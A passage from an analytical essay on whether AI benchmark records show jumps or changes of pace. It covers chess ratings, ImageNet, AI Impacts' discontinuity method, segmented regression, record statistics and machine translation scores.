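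But the choice of scale does not affect whether the trend continued. A change of pace changes the slope of the line on Elo's scale and the growth rate on the other, so it appears on both. The objection applies to Felten's claim about machine intelligence, not to the chess record.

Other readers thought that AlphaZero had overturned Felten's argument. He replied that its rating was probably around 3,500 points and that all programs would hit a ceiling within a few years. If a program makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves for each player, it makes one mistake every two games on average, so it plays about half its games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent it should draw those games and score at least 25% overall, which puts it no more than about 200 points below perfection. (If mistakes fall at random, about 61% of its games are free of them, so this bound is cautious.)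 Felten used Ken Regan's research on the error rates of programs to put perfect play at around 3,600 points.

The Swedish list did almost exactly that, ending at 3,586 in 2023. Ratings on other lists have gone past 3,600, but they don't refute him because each list has its own zero point. Pohl (2026), who runs one such list, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and warns that ratings of superhuman programs are not human Elo. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in one variant of chess and 3,829 in another.

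### Whether researchers' incentives smooth the curves

Records may also look smooth because teams often improve a system only until it beats the record, as Greenblatt (2021) suggests in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*. His example is batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers and makes training more stable. He argues that removing it from later networks would greatly harm them, but the paper that introduced it lowered the best top-5 error on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

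If teams stop early, later teams can make the remaining gains. A large advance would then appear in the record as several small ones, and a one-time jump would look like a few years of faster progress. The total gain over a decade would be about the same, so incentives can make a jump look more gradual but can't easily produce a long straight trend.

Batch normalization is a poor example, however. Microsoft published the 4.94% result in February 2015, only days before Google published batch normalization, so Google's team can hardly have been working towards that figure. Google's network made 28% fewer errors than the 2014 contest winner, which had an error rate of 6.7%. It improved on the record only slightly, mostly because two groups made large gains at nearly the same time.

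Teams in the yearly ImageNet contests had less reason to stop early because they did not know what score they had to beat. Contest winners made large jumps, including in 2015, which Greenblatt acknowledges as an exception. In chess, independent testers rate the programs, and Stockfish's developers accept any change that improves results over enough test games, whether or not the program already leads. Chess ratings nevertheless rose fairly steadily over decades, so stopping at the record cannot be the main reason for smooth progress there. It is a more plausible explanation for tasks such as question answering, where researchers chose when to publish and the first networks scored close to the previous best.

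### Solvers

Fields where deep learning did not take over are more useful as a control group than as evidence of its effects elsewhere. Their methods did not change, so there is no before and after to compare. But they also had faster computers in the 2010s, and if progress in all of them had sped up around 2012, hardware would be a more likely explanation for the gains in speech and vision.

Programs for Boolean satisfiability and integer programming, which Grace surveyed in 2013, still rely mainly on exact search because they have to prove that an answer is correct or that none exists, and a neural network's guess doesn't prove either. A network can suggest where to search next, but a solver makes such choices so often that waiting for the network may take more time than its suggestions save.

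The older methods kept improving. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared old and new satisfiability solvers on old and new computers. Gwern summarizes the results as a gain of about 2.5-fold since 2000, with slightly more of it coming from software than from hardware. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) estimated that integer programming algorithms had become about 50 times faster and computers about 20 times faster. That algorithmic gain means a doubling every three and a half years, much slower than the yearly doubling that Grace reported for some solvers. But the average understates progress because it leaves out problems that the old solvers could not finish. Neither study splits its period at 2012, so both are of limited use as controls.

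### Forecasting competitions

The M competitions, named after their organiser Spyros Makridakis, are public contests that compare forecasting methods. In the fourth, in 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 time series of business, economic and other data. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos report in *The M4 Competition* (2018) that all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a simple average of three standard statistical methods. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a statistical technique from the 1950s that gives recent data more weight. His forecasts were nearly 10% more accurate than the simple average.

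A network thus helped set the record, but only as part of a hybrid. Many of the series were too short for a network to learn much from unless it trained on many series at once, as Smyl's did. In the next competition, in 2020, entrants predicted Walmart sales, and most of the leading teams used decision trees instead of deep networks.

### Tabular data

Decision trees were also the standard choice for tabular data, such as a bank's table with a row for each customer and columns for age, income and past loans. A decision tree sorts the rows by a series of yes-or-no questions. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

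Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* Trees performed better on medium-sized tables of about 10,000 rows, even after a long search for the best settings for each method. The experiments suggested that this was partly because trees cope better with useless columns and can learn abrupt changes, such as a rule that applies only above a certain income, whereas networks tend to learn smooth functions. A network also could not easily reuse what it had learned elsewhere, because the columns of one table usually have nothing to do with those of another, whereas neighbouring pixels are related in much the same way in every photograph.

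Tabular foundation models have since weakened that last obstacle. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours.

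Results on TabArena, a benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues introduced in 2025, supported a more cautious conclusion. Foundation models did best on small tables, and other deep networks matched boosted trees when they had enough time and testers combined several models, but trees remained strong contenders. In November 2025, Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, released a version for tables of up to 50,000 rows and reported that it beat tuned trees on TabArena. This is the company's own claim, and its co-founder Frank Hutter helped create the benchmark, but anyone can rerun the tests.

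Tabular data is therefore no longer a field that deep learning has left unchanged, at least for small and medium-sized tables. A survey in 2022 would have counted it as evidence that trends continue without deep learning. The switch to deep learning came more than a decade later than in speech recognition, and the record is still too short to show whether progress on tables will now be faster.

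## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

The top chess rating rose by 303 Elo points in 2008, and AlexNet cut the record error rate on ImageNet by 9.4 percentage points in 2012. The units differ, so the two numbers don't show which record moved further from its trend. AI Impacts converts such jumps into the number of years the old trend would have needed to make the same progress. By this measure, the chess jump equaled about four years of progress and the ImageNet jump equaled three to six.

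AI Impacts developed the measure to study technology in general. It wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve abruptly on the way to human-level ability, so it looked for sudden advances in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other inventions. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) argues that if advanced AI comes with a large jump, it is more likely to arrive sooner than predicted, to shift power and to be dangerous.

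### How the calculation works

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps as they stood in December 2019. The researchers take each new record in turn and estimate the prior rate from the records before it. The size of the jump is then:

jump in years = (new record − last record) / prior rate − years since the last record

Suppose a record stands at 600 units after rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Extending the old trend to the date of the new record gives the same answer. The trend would have reached 610 units, and dividing the excess of 190 units by two units a year gives 95 years.

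Because the measure subtracts the time since the previous record, catching up does not count as a jump. If a record stands still for a century and then advances by a century's worth of progress at once, the jump is zero years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, and does not count anything under ten years as a discontinuity.

To calculate the prior rate, the researchers first choose the trend's shape and starting point. They assume a straight line or exponential growth unless the data clearly follow some other curve, and they lean towards exponential growth in ambiguous cases. They can move the starting point when the pace changes. If a record was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they might compare a 1992 result only with the trend since 1967. They don't restart the trend after a single jump, but after two in a row they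 treat the faster pace as the new trend. The prior rate is the average rate between the first and last records in the chosen period, not the slope of a line fitted to all of them.

A result can be decades ahead of such a trend without being surprising, because the earlier records may be too few or too erratic to support a forecast. A researcher therefore also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust". This judgement is subjective, and a bigger jump can count as robust even if the earlier trend is messier.

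### AlexNet on three scales

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010, the contest's first year, to 25.8% in 2011. At that rate of 2.4 points a year, the expected error for 2012 was 23.4%. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, which is 7.0 points lower. Dividing 7.0 by 2.4 gives a jump of 2.9 years of earlier progress.

AI Impacts doubted that error rates fall in a straight line, so it repeated the calculation with log error and with the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of images per mistake. It published jumps of 3, 4 and 6 years, and the contest results reproduce all three:

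| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | Expected in 2012 | AlexNet | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 23.4% | 16.4% | 2.9 years |
| Log error (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.56 (23.6%) | 4.04 | 4.1 years |
| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 4.21 (23.8%) | 6.10 | 5.7 years |

The choice of scale hardly changes the error rate expected one year ahead, but it does change how long the old trend would have taken to reach AlexNet's 16.4%. A straight line in raw error reaches that score in about 2015 and zero error in 2021. On the log scale, the error halves about every eight years and reaches 16.4% in 2016. If the number of images per mistake grows in a straight line, each halving takes twice as long as the one before, and the date is closer to 2018.

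Two results are too few to show which of these curves the record was following. AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend "entirely ambiguous" and prefers the log and reciprocal scales on general grounds. A longer record narrows the choice. For example, chess Elo ratings converted into odds had been growing exponentially for decades before the 2008 jump. Assuming linear growth in those odds would wrongly make the jump worth more than 100 years of earlier progress.

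Even with a long record, the size of a jump in years can depend on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend in Royal Navy warships if their sizes were growing exponentially. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead, and no warship made a jump of more than ten years. Neither estimate can be called the true one, because the hyperbola reached infinity only a decade or so later, and no real fleet could have followed it that far.

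### How much depends on the 2010 contest

AI Impacts requires at least two earlier records to measure a jump, and ImageNet had exactly two. Random error in the scores is a minor problem, because each contest had at least 100,000 test images, enough to measure an error rate to within a few tenths of a point. The bigger problem is that two records show only one year's progress, 2.4 points, and nobody knows whether that was a normal year.

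If the 2010 winner had got 27.2% of images wrong instead of 28.2%, AlexNet's jump would have been ten years on the reciprocal scale. For the same jump, the 2010 error rate would have had to be 26.9% on the log scale and 26.7% on the raw scale. A slightly better 2010 winner could therefore have made the same AlexNet result a moderate discontinuity.

The prior rate may also be too high, since the best 2012 entry with hand-designed features still got 26.2% of images wrong. At their average pace from 2010 to 2012, the older methods would have needed about 10 more years to reach AlexNet's score on the raw scale, 13 on the log scale and 17 on the reciprocal scale. AI Impacts compares records, not rivals in the same year, so this comparison departs from its rules, but it is arguably closer to what people want to know about a new method. It probably exaggerates the jump somewhat, because the organisers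 added many similar-looking dog breeds to the 2012 test, and the older methods may therefore have improved more than their scores suggest.

None of these assumptions gives a jump of 100 years, which would have required the 2010 and 2011 winners to be within about 0.15 points of each other.

### Records that had almost stopped

Measuring a jump in years means dividing by the earlier rate of progress, so the result grows without limit as that rate approaches zero. For example, AI Impacts puts the Eiffel Tower nearly 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure in existence at the time. The tower beat the previous record by 131 metres in both cases, but the first trend starts in prehistory and rises by little more than a centimetre a year, while the second starts in 1874 and rises by about two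 metres a year.

AI Impacts did not measure speech recognition, where the Switchboard plateau causes the same trouble. Suppose that the record was 14% in 2011 and that the next one was IBM's 8.0% in 2015. (There were probably others in between, which would split the jump into smaller steps.) The result depends mainly on where the earlier trend starts:

| Start of the earlier trend | Raw error | Log error | Reciprocal of error |
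|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 (43%) | −1 year | 4 years | 14 years |
| 2000 (19.3%) | 8 years | 15 years | 26 years |
| 2004 (15.2%) | 31 years | 44 years | 63 years |

The same improvement is either slightly behind the earlier trend or six decades ahead of it, depending on how it is measured. Small errors in the data matter too. If the 2011 record was really 15.0%, the jump on the raw scale with a 2004 start rises from 31 years of earlier progress to 241.

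AI Impacts' rules seem to favour the 1995 start, because they allow a new trend to begin when progress speeds up but not when it slows down. Starting in 1995 treats the plateau as a pause in a longer trend. Someone who thinks the older methods had run out of improvements would prefer the 2004 start, and the formula can't be used to choose between the two.

### Faster progress without a jump

A record can pull far ahead of its old trend without any single jump of ten years. By 2017, the ImageNet record was about 21 years ahead of the 2010 to 2011 pace, measured in log error. AlexNet accounts for only four of those years. If the trend still starts in 2010 but is updated with each new record, every jump from 2013 to 2017 is less than one year, because each fast year raises the prior rate for the next. Even with the prior rate fixed at its original level, the largest single jump is six years,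 in 2015.

This happens because the method measures each record from the last one. If progress doubles in speed and a new record comes every year, each record is only one year ahead of schedule. If the next record takes 15 years to arrive, the same doubling appears as a 15-year jump. The method is therefore especially likely to miss a slope change in annual contests.

The rate of progress changed in this way for some of the technologies in the investigation. The land speed record rose by 1.8 mph a year shortly before jet-propelled cars arrived, and by 164 mph a year afterwards. No record was more than ten years ahead of the trend across all earlier records, although AI Impacts found four moderate jumps when it divided the history into separate trends. The brightest artificial light improved by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years.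 The flash of argon gas that began this period, in 1943, was about 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, but Grace did not count the jump as robust because that trend was so unclear.

However, jumps and changes of speed often occur together. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump of ten years or more. At most six of the other 23 trends had a jump of that size. She concluded that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but warned that this quick observation needed checking. Part of the link may be an artefact, since a change of speed produces a jump when records are far apart. ImageNet fits her pattern, even though AlexNet's jump was too small to be on her list.

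### How common jumps are in other technologies

The investigation covered 37 trends according to Grace's post, or 38 according to the post's summary and the project's main page. Ten events caused large, robust jumps in at least one trend. Several involved crossing the Atlantic: the first two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. The others were the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun from the First World War and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Five more events, including the construction of the Burj Khalifa, caused moderate robust jumps. Another 48 put a record at least ten years ahead of its trend, but not clearly enough to count as robust.

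One event can affect several trends, so the number of jumps is higher than the number of events:

| | All jumps of at least 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

On average, large robust jumps contributed 14% of the total progress in a trend and occurred about once per thousand years of that trend. Grace had expected them to be rarer.

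These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for abrupt change. They asked for suggestions on social media and searched online for graphs with sudden rises. Discover reported that the project offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. AI Impacts therefore treats its rates as a loose upper bound.

Only two of the trends, chess ratings and ImageNet, concerned AI. Neither had a jump of ten years or more, but this is weak evidence that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies. Of the 38 trends, 18 had no such jump, so the chance that two trends picked at random would both lack one is more than a fifth. AI Impacts also had only a single ImageNet result to test.

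The type of measurement may be more informative. The 16 trends for product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends for how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large. Benchmark records are probably closer to the second group, because researchers work directly on improving the score. If so, a jump worth a century of earlier progress on an established benchmark would be more surprising than the overall rates suggest.

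### Verdicts that survive a change of scale

The case for measuring jumps in years is strongest when the jumps are enormous. Before 1945, the best explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength. Early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong. That is a jump of roughly 7,000 years on an exponential trend, and far more on a straight line. Grace acknowledges that her data contain many errors, but she would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three robust jumps. No other common unit would let her compare explosives with bridges and chess programs, and forecasters can see directly from the number of years how late a prediction from the old trend would have been.

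Jumps in AI records are much smaller, so the choices that hardly matter for nuclear weapons can decide the result. AlexNet was ahead of the earlier trend on all three scales, but by far less than 100 years. It is less certain whether it was more than ten years ahead. AI Impacts' own procedure puts it less than ten years ahead on every scale. Using the 15.3% error rate, which AlexNet reached with extra training images, raises the largest of the three figures only to seven years. But the procedure relies on one year of earlier progress, and the jump would be ten years or more if measured against the slower pace of the older methods in 2012.

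Object detection gives a more stable result. After a two-year stall, R-CNN brought the PASCAL VOC record back to its 2007–2011 trend line, so the jump is almost exactly zero years. Treating the distance from a perfect score as an error rate gives 0.7 years on the log scale and 1.6 on the reciprocal scale. The stall makes little difference because the method subtracts the years that passed without a record. If the trend started in 2011, however, there would be no earlier progress to compare with, and the formula would give no result.

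## Testing for a jump or a change of slope when records are few

Converting AlexNet's gain into years of earlier progress treats the earlier rate as known, although on ImageNet it comes from one pair of results. A statistical test asks instead whether a record left its trend by more than progress normally varies from year to year. Most such tests start from the equation that epidemiologists use for smoking bans, with an added term for random scatter:

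y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

Here y is the log error or Elo rating in year t, and T is the date of the possible break. D is 0 before T and 1 from T onward. The old slope is b, the jump is c and the change of slope is d. Fitting by least squares means choosing the four numbers that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. *Systematic Review of Antimicrobial Drug Prescribing in Hospitals* calls this method, segmented regression, the preferred one for short series.

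### Tests for known and unknown dates

If the date of the break is known, the usual choice is the test that the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all n points, then separate lines to the points before and after T, and compares the two fits:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₂ is the same sum around the two lines. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F has to exceed a threshold it would rarely reach by chance. A high F can come from a jump, a change of slope or both. To tell them apart, the analyst divides c and d by their standard errors, which measure how far each estimate typically differs from the true value.

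In 1993, Donald Andrews showed how to test for a break at an unknown date by calculating F at every possible date, except those near the ends of the series, and testing the largest value. The threshold must be higher because the largest of many values is often high by chance. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, extended the search to several breaks, using an algorithm to find the dates that minimize the total squared error. Estima, a statistical software company, warns that the method can't handle a trend that changes slope without a jump. That case requires fitting two lines that meet at the break.

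Another approach is to choose between models with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. With n points, k parameters and a sum of squared errors S, the two common ones are:

AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n)

A lower score is better. The penalty for extra parameters matters because a more flexible curve nearly always fits past data more closely. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that an S-shaped model fits the data better than an exponential curve, but notes that the comparison isn't rigorous because the S-shaped model has more parameters.

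Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies both criteria to 17 successive records on the organisation's index of AI capabilities. Two joined lines get an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for a single line, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. The AIC difference favours two lines by a factor of 13.5. However, AIC penalises extra parameters too lightly in small samples. With the standard correction for sample size, the factor falls to about 4, which still favours a break, but much less strongly.

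### What a short series costs

The uncertainty of a slope depends on how widely the years are spread. For n consecutive yearly points, the squared distances of the years from their average add up to n(n² − 1)/12. If results typically scatter by s around the line, the standard error of the slope is:

s · √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

When a trend line is fitted to one result a year, the standard error of its slope is 0.71s for three results, 0.32s for five, 0.11s for ten and 0.04s for twenty, where s is the standard deviation of the results around the line. If s is 0.2 halvings of the error rate, three results give a standard error of 0.14 halvings a year, which is more than the rate of progress on ImageNet from 2010 to 2011.

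A change of slope is the difference between two slopes, so its standard error combines the errors of both. The shorter period contributes most of the error, and a long record before the break can't make up for a short one after it. The Swedish chess list has 36 year-end ratings from before 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network, but only four from 2020 to 2023. Assuming ratings scatter by 50 Elo points around the trend, the old slope has a standard error of less than one point a year and the new one has a standard error of 22. The test could not reliably detect a change of less than about 45 points a year, which is most of the long-run pace of 54 points a year. A jump in a single year would have to be about 110 points to be detectable.

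Waiting helps quickly. The standard error shrinks roughly with the number of years to the power of 1.5, so detecting a slope change half as large takes only about 1.6 times as many years. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derive a law with the same exponent for a stylised model of AI research, in which ideas arrive either at a constant rate or at one that grows with each idea. The minimum number of ideas needed to tell the two cases apart is approximately:

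(12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is the amount by which the logarithm of the arrival rate grows with each idea, and z is 1.64 if the observer accepts a 5% chance of error. The formula gives about 15 ideas if each idea speeds up the next by 10%, and about 69 if the speed-up is 1%. These numbers are optimistic for benchmarks, because the observer in the model knows the old rate exactly and sees every idea arrive.

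A few data points can be enough to detect a change that is large compared with the scatter. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on learning losses from pandemic school closures, concludes from simulations that the method does not always need many time points. ImageNet should be a favourable case because its error rate dropped so much in 2012.

### The test on ImageNet

A line through two points fits them exactly, so the two ImageNet results from before 2012 cannot show how much results scatter around the trend. An analyst has to estimate the scatter from later years and assume that progress was equally uneven before 2012. On a log scale, a line fitted to the winners' error rates from 2012 to 2017 falls by 0.60 halvings a year, with a scatter of 0.21 halvings. The contests used so many images that hardly any of this scatter is measurement error, and most of it reflects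 faster progress in some years than in others.

With that estimate, the jump in 2012 is 0.56 halvings with a standard error of 0.50, and the change of slope is 0.47 halvings a year with a standard error of 0.30. Neither is close to the 2.8 standard errors needed for significance at the 5% level with so few points. The Chow test gives an F of 1.3, far below the 6.9 needed at the same level. If there were no break, an F at least this high would occur 37% of the time. One straight line through all eight log errors accounts for 98% of their variation.

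The standard test therefore fails to detect the best-known break in the history of AI benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that the earlier trend continued, because the test was unlikely to detect any break. With only two early points, a single line can pass close to both even if they belong to a much slower trend. If the test is run on raw error, F rises to 5.1, which is still below the threshold, and part of the rise comes from fitting straight lines to a curve that flattens towards zero.

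A slightly longer history would have changed the result for the slope. The following table assumes that earlier contests had taken place, that their results lay on the 2010 to 2011 line, and that the scatter was still 0.21. It gives the size of each estimate in standard errors:

| Contests before 2012 | Change of slope | Jump | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (actual) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
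| 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

One more contest would have been enough to detect the change of slope, but detecting the jump would have required about seven results from before 2012. The jump is harder to detect because the record kept falling by large and uneven amounts afterwards, so the fall in 2012 was not exceptional by comparison.

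If the analyst doesn't fix the date in advance, eight points allow five possible breaks with at least two results on each side. The best fit starts the second line in 2015, not 2012, and its F of 2.6 is also far from significant. Choosing 2012 therefore depends on already knowing that the method changed then.

### How records break the assumptions

Segmented regression is much better suited to studying a change in health policy than to studying benchmark records. *Impact of China's zero mark-up drug policy on drug cost* uses 50 monthly observations and takes its break date, September 2017, from the policy. Monthly costs could also rise or fall, whereas a record can only improve.

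Because records move only one way, errors in neighbouring years aren't independent. After an unusually good result, the record stays ahead of its trend until the trend catches up. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* notes that analysts usually have to adjust for this kind of correlation. If half of each year's error carries over to the next, the true standard error of a slope in a long series is about 1.7 times what the usual formula gives. Eight points are too few to estimate the carry-over, so any adjustment would be a guess.

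A record also improves in a field that makes no progress at all. If all entries come from the same distribution, each of the first n is equally likely to be the best, so the nth sets a record with probability 1/n. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) points out that this holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of records among n entries is:

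1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln(n) + 0.577

*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) gives this sum as the baseline for judging a series with a trend. The sum is 5.2 records among 100 entries and 7.5 among 1,000. A new benchmark would therefore show fast early progress and then a plateau, even if all the differences between entries were due to luck.

Rising interest can look like lasting progress in the same way. If the number of entries doubles every year, each year's entries make up about half of all those so far, so the record is broken in about half of all years even if methods don't improve. Such luck is a poor explanation for the sevenfold fall in the record ImageNet error from 2012 to 2017, but it matters more for small gains on benchmarks with many entries.

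Real entries are not independent either, because teams start from the best published system. Their scores may behave more like a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Results for independent entries no longer hold under such strong correlation, according to *Record statistics and persistence for a random walk with a drift* (2012). For a walk that is equally likely to step up or down, the expected number of records is about 1.13 times the square root of n, so 100 entries would produce about 11 records, compared with about 5 if they were independent. Even when entries are independent, a steady trend can make the chance of a record depend on whether the previous entry set one, according to *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011). A cluster of records after 2012 therefore does not prove that a new method had an effect.

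Researchers also publish improvements more readily than failures, which hides the attempts that would show how much scores vary. Benchmarks change too. Some of the ImageNet categories were new in 2012, so D in the regression marks a change in the benchmark as well as a new method, and c includes the effects of both.

The choice of date also creates bias. People test for a break in 2012 because they have seen AlexNet's result, but the Chow test's usual threshold is valid only for a date chosen independently of the data. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The rate for ImageNet is lower, because tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, but it is still above 5%. Using each field's adoption date doesn't remove the bias. If that date is the year a deep learning system first took the record, the record improved that year by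 definition, so the estimated jump will tend to be positive even if deep learning was no better than its rivals.

### Using every entry

The simplest remedy is to look at all the entries instead of only the winners. Comparing AlexNet with the other 2012 entries, for example, requires no estimate of the earlier trend and isn't affected by the change in categories.

An analyst with enough entries can fit separate lines for the old and new methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits one line to language models that reason in steps before answering and another to those that don't. It compares this fit with seven other candidate curves by how well each predicts later results left out of the fit, mainly over the following six months. It also repeats the analysis with the main numbered releases from three companies, instead of only the record-setting models, and reaches the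 same broad conclusions.

Fitting a separate line to each method works best if both methods stay in use. On ImageNet the older methods did not, so we can measure the gap in 2012 from the entries, but they provide little evidence of how the two slopes would have compared.

### Simulating a record with no break

An analyst can also estimate how often a test finds a break where none exists by simulating records from a steady trend. For each simulation, the analyst draws a realistic number of entries per year, keeps the best score so far, and searches for a break exactly as in the real record. After thousands of repetitions, the share of simulated records with an apparent break at least as large as the one in the real record gives a fairer p-value, which is the probability of such a result if the trend never changed. The simulation can include the ratchet, the choice of date and a growing number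 of entrants, but the p-value depends on how realistically these are modeled.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used simulated data to check a method for detecting accelerations. They first put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not the break indicator above), and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%, and a model with C equal to D scores 50%. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Harder benchmarks can extend the scale after easier ones reach their limit, which avoids a problem that ended the ImageNet series.

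The detector takes the models that were the best at their release, fits two lines with one break, and estimates the date of the break from the data. It reports an acceleration if the second slope is steeper than the first by more than a set factor, such as two. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

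But when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They describe the method as ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate. With a 38% false-alarm rate, a flag should raise the odds of a real acceleration by a factor of at most 2.6, even if the detector catches every real one. On real data, the second slope was 1.95 times the first, just short of the threshold.

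A ratio of slopes leaves out the uncertainty in each slope, which probably explains many of the false alarms. Epoch AI's analysis of 17 records estimates this uncertainty by resampling the data and refitting the lines. The 90% intervals are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The fitted lines have to meet at the break, so any real jump would distort their slopes. The 2026 report allowed for a jump, and on three of its four measures the best-predicting model included both a jump and a faster trend. Epoch AI found no break on the fourth but notes that it had only about a year of earlier data, so the result is nearly as inconclusive as the Chow test on ImageNet.

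A single break may also be the wrong model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the work by Ho and colleagues, acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual, as the change in speech recognition was.

### When two measures disagree

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoid some of these problems, but their results depend heavily on the choice of score. In their benchmark, AI models design machine learning experiments and a separate coding agent runs them. They searched for a break at an unknown date and calculated the p-value with a bootstrap, which draws many artificial samples based on the data. To calculate an interval for the pace after the break, they chose the date again in every bootstrap sample, so the interval includes uncertainty about the break date.

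The same experiments gave different results on two measures. The first, how much less computing time a model needed than a human expert to reach the same score, showed a clear break in December 2025 (p < 0.001), after which the doubling time fell from 14 months to 3. The second, the model's final score relative to the expert's, showed no significant break (p = 0.12). A better statistical test can't settle which measure to use, just as it can't settle whether to use raw error or log error.

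### Pooling fields

Deep learning entered several fields, so an analyst can combine their short records. The regression gives each field its own starting point, earlier slope and adoption date, and estimates the average jump and change of slope across all of them. Suppose five fields each have three results before adoption and three after. If the estimated change of slope in one field has a standard error of s, the average across all five has a standard error of 0.45s, provided the fields are independent. A single field would need five results on each side to reach the same standard error.

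Because fields adopted deep learning at different dates, the analyst can test whether the gains came from something that affected every field in 2012, such as faster chips. If they did, the breaks should line up by calendar year instead of by adoption date. Halvings of error, BLEU points and Elo points can't go into one average. The analyst could divide each field's change by the scatter in its earlier results, but the fields with the shortest histories would then have the least reliable units.

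Pooling also exaggerates the evidence if the fields aren't independent. Researchers in different fields bought the same graphics processors and borrowed one another's network designs, so five fields may provide only two or three independent tests. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a similar doubt about two AI indices that both sped up in 2024, and suggests that a shared measurement flaw might explain the agreement. Another risk, for the years around 2012, is choosing fields because deep learning succeeded in them. A fair sample would include chess and tabular data, where the records changed late or only slightly.

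## Machine translation: whether the scores show a break

Machine translation scores are hard to use in a pooled test, even though the contests began long before deep learning, because the organisers usually chose new sentences for each contest and BLEU scores depend heavily on the sentences. When neural systems overtook the older ones between about 2014 and 2016, people who rated the translations saw a large improvement. BLEU scores rose less, and in some comparisons they didn't rise.

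### Why the NIST scores don't form a curve

NIST ran public evaluations of machine translation in 2008, 2009 and 2012. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the best score for Arabic to English was 47.7 in the 2008 results (NIST, 2008) and 41.3 on a new test in NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012). For Chinese to English, the best scores were 32.0 and 31.6. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that translation from Arabic became much worse in four years.

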